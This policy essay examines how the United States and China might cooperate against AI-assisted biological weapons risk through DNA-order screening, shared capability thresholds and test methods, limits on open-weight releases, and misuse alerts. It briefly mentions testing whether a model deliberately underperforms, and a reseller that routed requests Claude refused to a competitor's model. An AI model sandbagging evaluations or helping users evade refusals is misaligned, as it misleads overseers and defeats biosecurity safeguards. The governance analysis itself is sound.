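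In September 2025, Wang Leifan and two colleagues at Tianjin University wrote in *基因合成筛查的机制及应用* that no national law in China explicitly required gene synthesis companies to screen orders. In *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), Epstein, Williams and Sharkey write that American policy developed through a series of reactions after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002. Washington issued voluntary guidelines in 2010, and in 2024 used federal research money as an incentive for companies to comply. In May 2025, Trump ordered officials to revise the system and extend it to research without federal funding. A bipartisan bill in Congress would set comprehensive standards, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.

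Chinese companies that make synthetic DNA screen orders unevenly. Weiwen Zhang's *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2025) presented a survey of the industry that ended in March 2025. Companies used different software and standards, and screened domestic orders less strictly than foreign ones. Their profit margins were very low, and they worried about the cost of compulsory screening. China had about an eighth of the world market for synthetic DNA in 2023, so a gap in its screening would matter abroad too.

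Each government could make screening compulsory at home and agree with the other on a minimum standard. Neither would have to reveal much about its AI. The orders themselves are sensitive because they show what a country's laboratories are working on.

Wang and colleagues object that American screening rules also enforce American export controls. Companies that follow the rules check foreign customers against US government lists of restricted people and organisations, so a Chinese laboratory could be refused harmless DNA because of sanctions. Wang and colleagues want China to build its own screening system while helping to write international standards.

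The two countries could probably solve this problem by agreeing on which DNA sequences deserve attention and letting each country decide which customers to trust. SecureDNA, a free screening system, uses cryptography so that a company can check an order without disclosing it to whoever runs the database. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua was among the Chinese, American and European researchers who designed it.

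### Thresholds and test methods

The two countries could set a shared threshold for when a model gives too much help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and require safeguards beyond it. Some developers already have their own thresholds. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has its yellow and red lines. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes requiring frontier developers to test for biological weapons risk and answer to a government agency, but only under American law.

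The two governments could agree on a definition without revealing anything. Test results are more sensitive, because a government that reported a model over the threshold would tell its rival how strong the model was and that it was worth stealing. A first agreement would therefore probably let each country judge its own models, and each would have to trust the results the other reported.

A threshold also needs a reliable test. Testers in the two countries could tell each other how they recruit participants, choose a comparison group, score answers and check whether a model is deliberately underperforming. Each side would keep its questions and answers secret to avoid sharing hazardous content. They could also compare results on harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills to hazardous ones.

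Bessent already expects the two governments to share testing methods. In the Tsinghua collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University recommends that both countries start with small steps, including holding limited exchanges between regulators and research institutes and adopting basic guardrails on model outputs about chemistry and biology.

Some Chinese officials may suspect that the exchanges are a way for Washington to gather intelligence. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former officials' argument that AI talks give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Because that argument is public, it could add to Chinese suspicion. But China would also learn about American testing, and the country with less experience of biological testing probably has more to learn.

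### Open weights and alerts

Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, proposes that developers decide which abilities to release instead of simply choosing between open and closed models. They could publish a model with general reasoning skills but restrict one with proven abilities related to biological or chemical weapons. Outside biosecurity experts would test each model first, and developers could release it in stages or delay releasing the weights. CFG's *Beyond the binary* proposes a similar tiered system.

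Filtering the training data, as TC260 suggests, would protect better than teaching a finished model to refuse questions, because getting past a model's refusals doesn't give users knowledge the model never had. Users could still train the model on the missing material, and a strong model might work out some of it or look it up.

China would give up more than the United States under such rules, since several of its leading models are open-weight and free release is part of its strategy abroad. Even so, in a 2025 article in *Science*, Chinese specialists, including legal scholars and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, noted that Chinese rules exempt open-source models but recommended "a more cautious approach" to the most capable ones because someone might misuse them. Restricting open release is the only measure discussed here that would slow frontier AI, and it would delay the release of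 models without limiting their training.

Alerts about attempted misuse would cover people already trying to get dangerous help. In Anthropic's first case, a reseller gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to American models from countries Anthropic doesn't serve. When Claude refused a request, the reseller's platform sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic closed the accounts and told the other affected AI companies and government authorities, but the reseller was back within days. Warning one company does little good if users can turn to another that hasn't been warned, and that company could easily be in another country.

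Once a company had alerted its own government, that government could pass the alert to the other through the new incident channel. The alert might reveal who the user was and how the company caught them. Either government would probably warn the other about a terrorist planning an attack there. But if the user worked at the other country's military institute, the alert would amount to an accusation, and officials would be more likely to keep it for their own intelligence services.

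### COVID-19, the weapons ban and biotechnology ties

The two governments blame each other for the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2025 the White House published a web page that attributed the virus to a laboratory leak in Wuhan. Later that month the Chinese government issued a white paper suggesting that the virus might have appeared earlier in the United States. In June, experts advising the World Health Organization said China still had not provided data they needed to determine how the pandemic began.

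The dispute between the United States and China over how COVID-19 began hinders warnings about biological threats more than it hinders DNA screening or AI model testing, which companies and laboratories can do without settling it. American officials who believe that China hid the start of that pandemic will doubt that it would promptly report another biological threat, and Chinese officials may fear that a frank report would be used as evidence against them.

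China and the United States have long distrusted each other over biological weapons. Both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and bans developing or possessing such weapons. The US State Department has repeatedly questioned whether research at Chinese military institutes complies with the convention, and Chinese officials have accused the United States of hiding military work in laboratories abroad.

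Neither accusation is easy to check because the convention has no inspectors. Negotiations on a verification system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Xiao Xi, an international relations scholar at Jilin University, lists the lack of binding verification among the main weaknesses in governing AI-related biological risks, and wants the UN to play a larger role. Concordia AI sees possible common ground because Trump and a senior State Department official both spoke in the second half of 2025 in favour of using AI to verify compliance with the convention. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would reject centralised international control of AI. The United States would therefore probably resist a verification system run by the UN.

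The AI race could make the suspicion worse. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Nathan Paxton argues that rivals tend to assume the worst of each other and that distrust in one field spreads to others. If Washington seeks AI superiority and shuts China out, Chinese leaders may begin to suspect that it wants biological weapons as well. Better inspections might not remove that suspicion, because the same equipment and research can be used to make a vaccine or a weapon. Cooperation against private attackers partly avoids this problem, since neither government has to judge what the other's scientists intend.

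The two countries are also cutting ties in biotechnology. In May 2025 Trump ended federal funding for risky pathogen research in China and some other countries, and that December Congress restricted federal purchases from Chinese biotechnology companies that Washington considers a security concern. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing’s Asymmetric Securitization of Genomic Data*, China has kept human genetic samples and sequencing data inside the country for more than 25 years, and has proposed that scientists deposit data in a state gene bank before publishing it abroad. Van der Kley's *PRC Fears Dependence on US-led Core Biotech Tools* describes Chinese worries about relying on American laboratory technology.

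These restrictions would rule out a joint laboratory or a shared customer database, but they could still allow agreements under which each country works within its own borders and shares only its standards and methods.

### Which measures are most plausible

The measures that require each government to act at home, and to reveal little about its models or scientists, have the best prospects.

| Measure, most plausible first | Main reason for its place | What would show progress |
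|---|---|---|
| Exchange of test methods | Bessent already expects it, and the hazardous questions can stay secret | Both countries test their own models with the same published method |
| Screening of DNA orders | Each country can legislate alone | China makes screening compulsory for domestic orders, and Congress passes its bill |
| Alerts about private attackers | A channel is planned, but companies must report first | TC260 adds biological misuse to its emergency guidelines, and the two governments exchange a test message |
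| Shared capability thresholds | A definition is easy to share, but results reveal a model's strength | The same definition appears in TC260's guidelines for catastrophic risks and in an American rule |
| Safeguards before the release of open weights | China would give up more, and users can remove many safeguards | A regulator delays or restricts a leading open model because of its biological abilities |

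If China delayed the release of a leading open model because of biological risks, that would be the strongest evidence that it might slow frontier development, since no Chinese regulator is publicly known to have stopped a domestic release for that reason. But the delay could reflect a fear of terrorists rather than a fear of losing control of AI.
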